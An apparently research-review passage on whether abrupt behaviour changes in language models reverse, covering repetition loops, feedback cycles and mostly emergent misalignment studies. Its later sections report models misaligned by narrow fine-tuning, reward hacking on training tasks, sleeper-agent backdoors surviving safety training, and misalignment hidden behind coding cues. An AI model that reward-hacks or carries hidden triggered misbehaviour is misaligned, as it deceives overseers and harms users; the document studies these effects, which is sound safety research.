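The experiment is closer to a hard onset where two stable cycles coexist. At T = 0.70, the chaotic motion that grew out of the three-step cycle ends at α = 0.0653, and the system jumps to the "is it" cycle. Jones took a state from that cycle at α = 0.0655 and used it to start the system at α = 0.0642. The system stayed in the "is it" cycle, whereas the usual starting state led to the three-step cycle at the same α. The heated tube likewise keeps humming after the power drops below the level where the hum began. In Jones's system, however, the jump occurs where a chaotic state ends,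 not at a Hopf point.

Jones also proved that the full network has both a two-step cycle and a three-step cycle at α = 0.06468 and T = 0.71. Both cycles are stable, meaning that each attracts all states close enough to it. The proof uses interval arithmetic, in which a computer calculates with ranges wide enough to contain every rounding error. It covers only states within about 2⁻⁶⁸¹ of one cycle and 2⁻⁷⁰⁰ of the other, so it does not show how likely the system is to reach either cycle.

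Ordinary numerical scans suggest that coexistence is common. Jones mapped one region of temperatures and steering strengths eight times, either starting from different states or following each cycle from one setting to the next. Both families of cycles appeared at 9,675 of the 49,152 settings, or about 20%.

Some bistable ranges are much narrower. At T = 0.7015, two different six-step cycles are both stable for α between 0.072907 and 0.072992, a range whose width is only about 0.1% of α. At the upper end, one of the cycles disappears in a fold. A scan of α in steps of 0.0001 could miss the whole range, as happened with the narrow hysteresis loop in one of the heated tubes.

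Ordinary text generation differs from this system because the text gets longer at every step and the sampler feeds back one token instead of an average. Even a little randomness changes the behaviour near a fold. When Jones replaced the exact average with the average of eight randomly chosen tokens, the slow passages shortened from 120 steps to about 8. The experiment shows that a trained network with fixed weights can have two stable behaviours at one setting, but it doesn't show that a chatbot does. Jones did not test any safety property, and advises only that people who steer systems with this kind of feedback expect behaviour near the boundaries to depend on the system's history.

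### Repetition in ordinary text

Language models often get stuck repeating a phrase when the sampling temperature is low. Farid tested GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on 40 prompts. When he always picked the most probable token, 37 of the texts ended in a loop. With random sampling, 68% of texts ended in a loop at a temperature of 0.3, 27% at 0.5, at most 6% at 0.7 and none at 0.9 or above. Each text that loops starts doing so abruptly, but the share of texts that loop falls gradually as the temperature rises.

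Once a loop has started, it becomes harder to leave. A model gives every token a score, called a logit, and the softmax formula turns these scores into probabilities. If the token that continues the loop leads a single competitor by a gap Δ, the chance of leaving at that step is

1/(1 + e^(Δ/T)).

When Δ/T is large, the chance of leaving the cycle at a given step is nearly e^(−Δ/T), the same exponential form as for escape over a barrier. In GPT-2, the gap grew as the cycle repeated, and the median of the smallest gap in a cycle rose from 0.36 in the second cycle to 3.63 in the twentieth. At T = 0.5, a rise of this size cuts the chance of leaving at the step with the smallest gap from 33% to 0.07%.

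This makes the text's history important but sets no fixed threshold. Farid found that the gap eventually levels off, so a long enough text would leave the loop at any temperature above zero. The temperature at which half of the loops last for N cycles falls roughly as 1/ln N. Similarly, a noisy oscillator leaves rest at a lower setting when the experimenter waits longer.

### Emergent misalignment

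Emergent misalignment is broad harmful behaviour in a language model after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples. It need not affect every answer. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) studied models fine-tuned on medical, financial and sports examples, and tested them on 168 prompts outside those subjects. Between 27% and 35% of their answers were misaligned. Emergent misalignment is therefore naturally measured by the rate of misaligned answers, which could in principle grow smoothly or jump during training. Rates measured after training cannot show which happened.

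Two studies from 2025 followed the change during training, and *Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems* (2026) summarises both. Turner and colleagues used rank-1 LoRA, a very restricted form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged and adds a correction built from two vectors. They found that the model learns the direction for misalignment within a narrow window of training steps. The transition appeared in the trained parameters and in how misaligned behaviour scaled, across several model families and sizes.

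Arnold and Lörch described such transitions with order parameters, which in physics are quantities that distinguish one phase from another, as magnetisation does in iron. They found that behaviour changed well after the peak in the gradient norm, which measures how steeply the loss changes with the weights. The peak can therefore serve as an early warning, and when the transition appears to happen depends on which quantity one plots.

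*Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems* calls phase transitions in this kind of fine-tuning an established phenomenon. The results it summarises show a rapid change, but a narrow window of training steps is not evidence of a hard onset, because a small tendency that grows exponentially and then levels off, as in r′ = r − r³, would also produce a quiet period followed by a rapid rise. The delay between the gradient peak and the change in behaviour does not show whether the onset was hard either, because behaviour may respond only once an internal change has become large enough, whether that change was smooth or abrupt.

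A hard onset would require two states that both persist under the same training conditions, one with few misaligned answers and one with many. Researchers could look for them by continuing to train an ordinary model and a misaligned one on the same data mixture until their behaviour stops changing.

### When a smooth change looks like a leap

A measurement can make a change look abrupt. Prakash and Dontabhaktuni (2026), in *Phantom Transitions in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, trained small language models on ten sentences in which the correct next word has a close synonym. In one sentence, the model had to learn "longing" instead of "yearning". They measured the models after every training step. In SmolLM-360M, little happened for several steps, and then the probability of "longing" jumped from 0.5 to 0.95 in one step.

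In that step, the measured gap between the two words' scores changed by only 0.009, about as much as in earlier steps. Prakash and Dontabhaktuni conclude that the leap was a "phantom" transition, in which the underlying scores changed smoothly and the softmax formula turned that change into a jump.

The softmax alone cannot account for so large a jump, however. A word's probability changes by at most a quarter of the change in its score relative to the others, so a change of 0.009 in the score would add only about 0.002 to the probability. For the probability to rise from 0.5 to 0.95, the score of "longing" relative to all the other words combined must rise by ln 19, about 2.9. The measured gap compares only two words and uses embeddings scaled to the same length, whereas the model's real scores also depend on the embeddings' lengths. The real scores may therefore have changed much more in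 that step, so the measurement does not show that everything before the softmax changed smoothly.

Prakash and Dontabhaktuni also repeated the training with the embeddings frozen. The number of sentences with a sharp jump fell from nine to none in SmolLM-360M and from ten to none in GPT-2-medium. But all ten sentences still jumped in LLaMA-3.2-1B, and jumps also occurred in Pythia-70M, so a jump does not require the embeddings to move. Freezing them does not rule out an abrupt change elsewhere in the network, because training still altered other parts of it. The smooth results also don't show that moving embeddings caused the original jumps, because training with frozen embeddings was much slower. In SmolLM-360M, "longing" did not overtake its rival within the 50 steps of the test.

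The effect of the learning rate is better evidence that a gradual change can look like a leap when the steps are too coarse. For the sentence whose correct word was "purpose", the change was gradual at a learning rate of 0.00002 but sharp at 0.00003. At a higher learning rate, more of the same rise can happen in one step. Step size similarly affected the apparent jump in one of the turbulent combustors.

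Simpler measurements also produce jumps. Suppose the difference between two words' scores rises from −0.005 to +0.005. Their probabilities barely change, but a sampler that always picks the more probable word switches from one to the other. If the difference falls again, the sampler switches back at the same point, so the jump has no hysteresis.

Test scores can also make gradual improvement look abrupt. If a ten-step problem counts as solved only when every step is correct, raising the accuracy per step from 80% to 95% raises the score from 11% to 60%. Farid's survey cites work by Schaeffer and colleagues, who found that discontinuous scores account for part of the sudden appearance of abilities in larger models. It also describes grokking, in which a model's accuracy on new problems jumps long after the model has mastered its training examples. Nanda and colleagues found that measures of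 the network's internal workings improve steadily before this jump.

Outputs can also hide a change. Along one line of settings, Jones found 182 settings where the fed-back state moved chaotically. In 65 of these, the most probable token repeated in an exact cycle for all 2,000 recorded steps, so someone reading only those tokens would have concluded that the system had settled into a simple loop.

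### Proofs, measurements and conjectures

Farid's survey covers about 200 papers and sorts the parallels between dynamical systems and language models by the evidence for them. "Proved" means that someone has proved the result for a model of the process, which may be much simpler than a real network. "Measured" refers to trained networks. These entries bear most directly on abrupt change:

| Concept | Training | Text generation |
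|---|---|---|
| Cycles | two-step cycles in gradient descent: proved | repetition loops: measured |
| Period doubling and chaos | simple models: proved; two-step cycle followed by irregular motion in a small transformer: measured | feedback of averaged output: measured |
| Slow passage past a vanished state | abrupt learning: proved | no study listed |
| Phase transition | grokking: proved and measured | change from repetitive to incoherent text: measured |
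| Escape through noise | leaving a minimum of the loss: proved | leaving a repetition loop: proved and measured |
| Basins of attraction | which minimum training reaches: measured | which prompts lead to loops: conjectured |

Jones's slow passages past the vanished "is it" cycle could fill the empty entry in the table, at least for averaged output. The table has no row for Hopf bifurcations, Neimark–Sacker bifurcations or hysteresis. Its entry on basins of attraction is the most relevant to a hard onset. Jones proved that two stable cycles can coexist when a model receives its own averaged output, but Farid lists separate basins for ordinary text generation only as a conjecture.

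## Do abrupt changes in AI models reverse?

Returning the control parameter to its old value should restore an AI model's old behaviour if the change had a soft onset. After a hard onset, the new behaviour should persist until the parameter moves back past the fold point or a disturbance pushes the state back across the threshold.

In emergent misalignment, the control parameter could be the share of bad examples in the training data. Suppose misaligned answers become common when the share rises above 25%, and a researcher then continues training the misaligned model on a mixture with 20% bad examples. The misaligned answers fade if the onset was soft but persist if it was hard, even though an ordinary model trained on the same mixture stays aligned. In the hard case, the share might have to fall to 10%, say, before the misaligned model recovers.

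Stopping the training does not test whether the change reverses, because the weights stay fixed and the misaligned behaviour continues after either a soft or a hard onset.

### Two routes to the same setting

Pollanen (2026), in *The Viscosity of Logic*, looked for hysteresis in direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO fine-tunes a model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, making the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one. It measures this change against a fixed copy of the starting model, called the reference. A number β controls how training balances fitting the preferences against staying close to the reference.

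Pollanen trained Mistral-7B, LLaMA-2-7B and Qwen-1.5-7B, which have about seven billion weights each, at 13 values of β from 0.0005 to 0.1. Each run started from a fresh copy of the model and lasted 200 steps. Pollanen then gave the models 14 short tests, three of them in logic. A positive score means the model assigns a higher probability to the right answer than to a wrong one.

Qwen's scores changed smoothly with β. LLaMA's logic score stayed negative throughout, although some of its other scores changed. Mistral's logic score was positive only in a narrow range:

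| β | Logic score |
|---|---|
| 0.002 | −0.64 |
| 0.006 | −0.23 |
| 0.008 | +0.16 |
| 0.009 | −0.06 |
| 0.010 | +0.04 |
| 0.012 | +0.15 |
| 0.015 | −0.04 |
| 0.020 | −0.02 |
| 0.050 | −0.44 |

Pollanen calls this a phase transition, but the scores could also come from a smooth hump with some noise. At β = 0.006, the scores of five runs that differed only in their random seed had a standard deviation of about 0.13. The six scores from β = 0.008 to 0.020 all lie within 0.13 of their average, so the changes of sign among them may be due to chance. Zero is also not a special value, since the score of +0.04 at β = 0.010 is the average of one clearly positive result and two clearly negative ones.

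A better sign of an abrupt change is the "roughness" of training, which measures how much the gap between preferred and rejected answers fluctuates from step to step. Roughness fell by 37% between β = 0.008 and β = 0.009.

To test for hysteresis, Pollanen trained Mistral to β = 0.01 by two routes, with five random seeds each. One used β = 0.01 for 200 steps. The other used β = 0.02 for 200 steps and then β = 0.01 for another 200.

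| Score | 0.01 only | 0.02, then 0.01 | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | +0.29 | −0.12 | 0.032 |
| Format | −0.76 | −1.02 | 0.021 |
| Resistance to false claims | −0.75 | −1.71 | 0.109 |

The longer route gave a lower logic score for every seed. A rank test, which ignores the size of the differences, gives p = 0.0625, the lowest value possible with five pairs. The difference is therefore probably real, though five pairs and three logic questions are limited evidence.

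The cause of the difference is less clear, because the second route also involved twice as much training. Pollanen treats the extra training as a reason to expect better scores, but longer fine-tuning can also damage skills that the training data do not cover. The experiment has no control run of 400 steps at β = 0.01, so it cannot separate the effect of having been at 0.02 from the effect of longer training.

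The experiment also does not show that the loss is permanent, though Pollanen suggests it is by comparing it to the hardening of bent metal. The model spent only 200 steps at 0.01 after leaving 0.02, so its logic score may still have been recovering.

### Does a larger β mean more pressure?

In the usual derivation of DPO, β weights a penalty for moving away from the reference model, so a larger β means less pressure on the model to follow the preferences. Pollanen describes a larger β as more pressure, but later suggests that the pull towards the reference model may dominate above β = 0.01, which fits the usual reading.

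Both descriptions have some basis in the formula. For one pair of answers, let h be the amount by which training has widened the gap between their log-probabilities, compared with the reference. DPO minimises

−ln σ(βh), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

At h = 0 the slope of this loss is −β/2, so doubling β makes the loss fall twice as fast at first. But the loss flattens once βh is well above 1, which happens at a smaller h when β is larger. If people prefer the same answer 90% of the time, the average loss is lowest at βh = ln 9, or about 2.2, so h is about 220 at β = 0.01 and about 110 at β = 0.02.

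A larger β therefore pushes the model harder at first but leaves it closer to the reference. Pollanen used the AdamW optimiser, which rescales the gradients and so removes most of the difference in the initial push. If the preference margins in the paper include the factor β, as they do in common training software, then h was about 530 after training at β = 0.01 and 250 at β = 0.02, so the model trained at 0.02 moved about half as far.

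On this reading, the longer route went from weaker to stronger pressure, so Pollanen's warning against starting training with strong pressure and then relaxing it would be backwards. The two routes still ended at the same β with different scores, so path dependence remains an open question. A better test would approach 0.01 from both 0.005 and 0.02, with the same number of steps.

### Realignment after a hundred or so examples

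Emergent misalignment can be easy to reverse. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) made OpenAI's GPT-4o misaligned by fine-tuning it on 6,000 examples of insecure code, then fine-tuned it on secure code. About 120 secure examples, 2% of the number of insecure ones, reduced the rate of misaligned answers to 0.1%, a single ambiguous answer. The paper reports that this took 35 training steps, while OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) reports 30, which matches 120 examples at four per step.

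Correct health advice, though unrelated to code, worked almost as well and left 0.5% of answers misaligned after 35 steps. But the model trained on health advice still wrote insecure code more often than the one trained on secure code. On a broader set of tests, some misaligned behaviours had not returned to their original level after 180 steps. Wang and colleagues limit their conclusion to this type of misalignment.

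Such a quick recovery could follow either a soft or a hard onset. In separate runs from the original model, Wang and colleagues found misalignment with 25% incorrect health advice, and mild misalignment with 75% insecure code. Retraining on correct examples alone takes the share of bad examples from 100% to zero, which is far below the onset and probably below any fold point too. The experiment therefore rules out only a bistable range that extends to zero. To find a narrower one, the researchers would have to retrain the misaligned model on a mixture with a share of bad examples just below the onset.

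Retraining a misaligned model on harmless data from another subject does not always correct it. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment*, a 2026 study of Qwen2.5-32B, found that retraining on one narrow task reduced the misalignment caused by two datasets but not the misalignment caused by bad medical advice. The first two datasets had made the model worse at that task, whereas the medical one had made it better. The paper suggests that retraining works by restoring a damaged skill, but three datasets are too few to establish this.

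Steering can also suppress misalignment. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) steered models by adjusting single features, which are directions in a model's internal activations that correspond to recognisable concepts. This brought the rate of misaligned answers in misaligned models back to nearly normal, while steering ordinary models the other way caused misalignment in up to 62% of their answers.

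Steering leaves the weights unchanged, so the misaligned behaviour returns when the steering stops. In this respect it differs from the pulse that silenced the squid axon, because the axon stayed silent after the pulse had ended.

### When the corrective answers are longer

In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) looked for hysteresis in emergent misalignment. They used 6,000 financial questions, each with a safe answer and a risky one. They trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on the risky answers, then the safe ones, then the risky ones again. Other runs used the opposite order. At intervals, they asked the model eight harmless questions 50 times each and had another model judge the answers.

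The first round of training on risky answers made the model misaligned, and about 40 safe examples then removed most of the misalignment. When Rao and colleagues trained the model on the risky answers again, it stayed aligned. The same data therefore had different effects depending on the model's earlier training.

However, the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When Rao and colleagues repeated the experiment with answers of similar length, the risky data could misalign the realigned model again. The apparently lasting protection was therefore an effect of answer length, not a sign of a second stable state.

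The effect on the speed of recovery is less clear. The paper's abstract says that rapid realignment largely disappears once the lengths match, but the caption of the corresponding graph says that the model still realigned soon afterwards. Longer answers could speed up recovery because 40 long answers contain more text to learn from than 40 short ones. The number of corrective examples is therefore a poor measure of how easily a change reverses unless the examples are similar in length.

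### What standard tests can miss

Even when a retrained model passes the usual tests, some misalignment may remain. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), Dubiński, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 helpful and harmless answers. The resulting model gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions. But when they asked it to format its answers as a Python string, which resembles the insecure-code data, 0.41% of its answers were misaligned, about ten times the rate without that instruction.

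Most of the misalignment had gone. The remaining 0.41% is about 10 misaligned answers out of 2,400 (eight questions, 100 answers to each, three training runs), whereas the original GPT-4o gave none with the same cue.

Cues matter much more when the good and bad examples are mixed from the start. With 20% insecure code in the mixture, fewer than 0.4% of GPT-4o's answers to the standard questions were misaligned, compared with 22.3% when the coding cue was present. At 90% insecure code, the rate on the standard questions was still below 0.4%. A researcher who used only these questions would see almost no change as the share of bad examples rose from 20% to 90%.

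Dubiński and colleagues also describe a 2025 Anthropic study by MacDiarmid and colleagues of misalignment that arose from reward hacking, which means cheating on training tasks to get high scores. Later safety training with human feedback removed the misalignment in tests that resembled ordinary chats, but up to 70% of it remained in some tests where the model worked as an agent.

This remainder is much larger, and more worrying for models that carry out tasks by themselves. It is still not evidence of a hard onset, because the safety training used chat-like prompts and may not have changed how the model behaved as an agent. Training on agent tasks could show whether the remaining misalignment resists correction or just had not been trained against.

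Deliberately planted behaviour can be even harder to remove. In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues trained "sleeper agent" models to misbehave when a trigger appeared. According to Dubiński and colleagues, the behaviour survived further fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and training on prompts designed to provoke it.

### The same score, but a faster relapse

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, examined whether longer training on misaligned answers makes recovery harder. They fine-tuned models on such answers for different numbers of steps, then switched to benign ones. Misalignment fell back to about its original level within a few steps of the switch, however long the earlier training had lasted.

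Retrained models whose scores were close to the original model's then went through the bad training again. Those that had spent longer on misaligned answers the first time became misaligned faster the second time. The models had looked equally well aligned before the second round, so the score did not capture everything that determined their later behaviour.

Their theory includes a simple case that helps to explain why recovery alone is not surprising. Suppose a model produces a single token, and S is the probability that this token is aligned. One training step changes S by approximately

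ηS(1 − S)[D − SP₊ + (1 − S)P₋].

Here η is the learning rate. D is positive if the training data resemble the model's aligned outputs more than its misaligned ones, and negative if the reverse is true. P₊ and P₋ measure how concentrated the aligned and misaligned outputs are on a few tokens. The formula assumes that learning about one token doesn't directly change the scores of the others.

If D, P₊ and P₋ stay fixed, the bracket decreases steadily as S rises, so it is zero at only one value,

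S = (D + P₋)/(P₊ + P₋).

When this value lies between 0 and 1, training brings S to it from any starting point in between. With P₊ = P₋ = 0.5, for example, S settles at 0.2 when D = −0.3, at 0.1 when D = −0.4, and at zero when D = −0.5. Raising D again brings S back through the same values, as in a soft onset.

In real training, D, P₊ and P₋ change as the model learns, and Huang and colleagues attribute the faster relapse to such changes. A hard onset could still come from these changes, for instance if D increases quickly enough with S, but not from the formula with fixed coefficients, which has no hysteresis.

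### A pull back towards pretraining

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, found that further fine-tuning tends to move an aligned model back towards the behaviour it learned in pretraining, the initial training on a very large body of text. They call this elasticity. They fine-tuned models on 1,000 to 10,000 safe examples, then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. Safety fell quickly at first and then levelled off. It fell faster in larger models and those with more pretraining.

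They attribute this to the sizes of the datasets. In their theory, a disturbance changes the model's fit to each dataset in inverse proportion to the dataset's size. If the pretraining data are 1,000 times as large as the safety data, the model's fit to the safety data changes about 1,000 times as much as its fit to the pretraining data. They compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the softer spring stretches more.

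In an elastic return, a model moves back towards its pretrained behaviour, whereas just after a hard onset the new behaviour persists. The pretrained behaviour is not necessarily good. Huang and colleagues found that training on ordinary instruction examples, unrelated to safety, also made safety-trained models less safe. Safety declined more slowly when the earlier safety examples were more varied.

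Ji and colleagues' results also show that a model's earlier training can have lasting effects that its safety score does not capture. Models with more safe training started out safer, but ended up less safe after the same unsafe training. This could not happen if the current score alone determined how the score would change during that training. In an equation such as r′ = μr + r³ − r⁵, an oscillation that starts larger than another at the same μ can never become smaller than it, because if the two ever became equal, they would stay equal. The models' scores did cross, so something else in their weights must have differed.

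### Path dependence without two stable states

Weights store the effects of earlier training, so a model's history can matter without bistability. Suppose a model has only two weights, u and v, which both start at zero. Its tendency to misbehave is u on prompts with a coding cue and u + v on all other prompts. Now train it in two stages:

1. Bad code raises u to 1 and leaves v at zero, so the tendency is 1 on both kinds of prompt.
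2. Retraining on ordinary prompts reduces u + v to zero. Gradient descent changes both weights by the same amount, so they end at u = 0.5 and v = −0.5.

The model now behaves perfectly on ordinary prompts, but its tendency to misbehave is still 0.5 when the coding cue appears. If the bad code returns, u needs to move only half as far as it did the first time. The example reproduces both the hidden trigger and the faster relapse.

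No threshold separates this model from one that never saw bad code. Every pair of weights on the line u + v = 0 fits the retraining data equally well, so the model can move along the line without increasing the loss. Such a line is called a flat direction. Longer retraining on the same prompts does not remove the difference between the two models, because all points on the line fit those prompts equally well. Similarly, the frictionless pendulum can follow loops of any size.

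Huang and colleagues relate their result to these flat directions, which earlier researchers had studied in simpler models. A network with billions of weights and a few thousand training examples probably has a great many of them.

Bistability and flat directions predict different results in several tests:

| Test | Two stable states | Flat direction |
|---|---|---|
| Push the settled model slightly | it returns | the change remains |
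| Start from many different models | they end in two groups | they end spread over a range |
| Go further past the onset before returning | the same final state | a larger lasting difference |
| Add a weak pull on all weights towards zero | both states survive | the difference slowly fades |

The fifth-degree equation at μ = −0.1, for example, has stable amplitudes only at 0 and 0.94, but in the model with two weights, u can end at any value. If a weak pull shrinks both weights at a rate of 0.01 per unit of time, the difference between u and v halves about every 69 units and eventually disappears. Pollanen's scores of +0.29 and −0.12 are as consistent with a flat direction as with two stable states.

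### A sweep in both directions

The decisive test would be to slowly raise the share of bad examples and then slowly lower it, starting each stage from the previous stage's weights. Training at each share would continue until the rate of misaligned answers stopped changing. Rao and colleagues came closest to this, but their loops switched between entirely risky and entirely safe answers, with no mixtures in between.

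Several details matter in such a sweep:

- The learning rate should stay constant. Many training schedules reduce it almost to zero, which would stop the weights from changing before the model had settled.
- Each stage needs enough new examples to prevent the model from memorising a small set.
- The good and bad answers should have similar lengths.
- The tests should include prompts that resemble the bad data as well as standard questions.
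- At each share, a model that has never been misaligned should receive the same total amount of training, which is the control that Pollanen's experiment lacked.

A full sweep from 0 to 100% and back in steps of five percentage points has 41 stages. The researchers could save most of this work by first finding the onset with a coarse sweep. If the rates on the way up and down differ, they should repeat the sweep with longer training at each share, because this shrinks a loop caused by slow learning.

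A loop that keeps its width could still come from a flat direction. To check, the researchers could train many models at one share inside the loop, including some that start out only partly misaligned. If the onset is hard, the less misaligned models should become aligned and the others fully misaligned. Random variation in the training examples may sometimes move a model from one group to the other, but two groups should remain visible if this noise is weak.

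### Removing the cause, retraining and reloading

If the cause of a change acts only while the model is running, removing it reverses the change in new conversations. Steering vectors and sampling temperature, for example, do not alter the model's weights, so a new conversation shows no trace of the change once the vector is switched off or the temperature is reset. A conversation already under way may still show it because the earlier text remains in the model's input, which is how a model can stay in a repetition loop. If the cause was training data, deleting the data does not change a model that has already learned from it.

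Retraining changes a model's weights but doesn't necessarily return them to their old values. In the studies of emergent misalignment, retraining was quick and removed most of the bad behaviour. A developer who relies on it should also test the model with cues from the bad data, if the data are known, and measure how quickly the bad behaviour returns when the model is given a few bad examples again. Including prompts with those cues in the corrective training could remove more of the hidden effects of the bad data. In the model with two weights, training on prompts both with and without the cues brings u and v back to zero.

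Reloading saved weights reverses the change after either a soft or a hard onset. The saved copy has the exact value of every weight, so loading it restores the model's earlier state, including properties that no test has measured. The operator of a heated tube has no saved state to reload and must bring the air and the metal back to rest by physical means.

However, the copy has to come from before the change, and it can be hard to tell when the change began. Wang and colleagues found that a feature linked to misalignment was already more active in models trained with 5% bad examples, although these models still scored zero for misalignment. The latest copy with a score of zero may therefore already carry part of the change. Reloading also discards anything useful the model has learned since the copy was saved, and training the restored model on the same data is likely to cause the problem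 again.

A developer can reload only the copies it controls. Once a model's weights are public, anyone can keep using a copy. Ji and colleagues point out that publication also makes it more serious if safety training is easy to reverse, since people who want to misuse a model can fine-tune it themselves. Reloading also does not undo the effects a model has already had. Insecure code that it wrote stays in use until someone finds and replaces it, and people may already have acted on its bad medical or financial advice.
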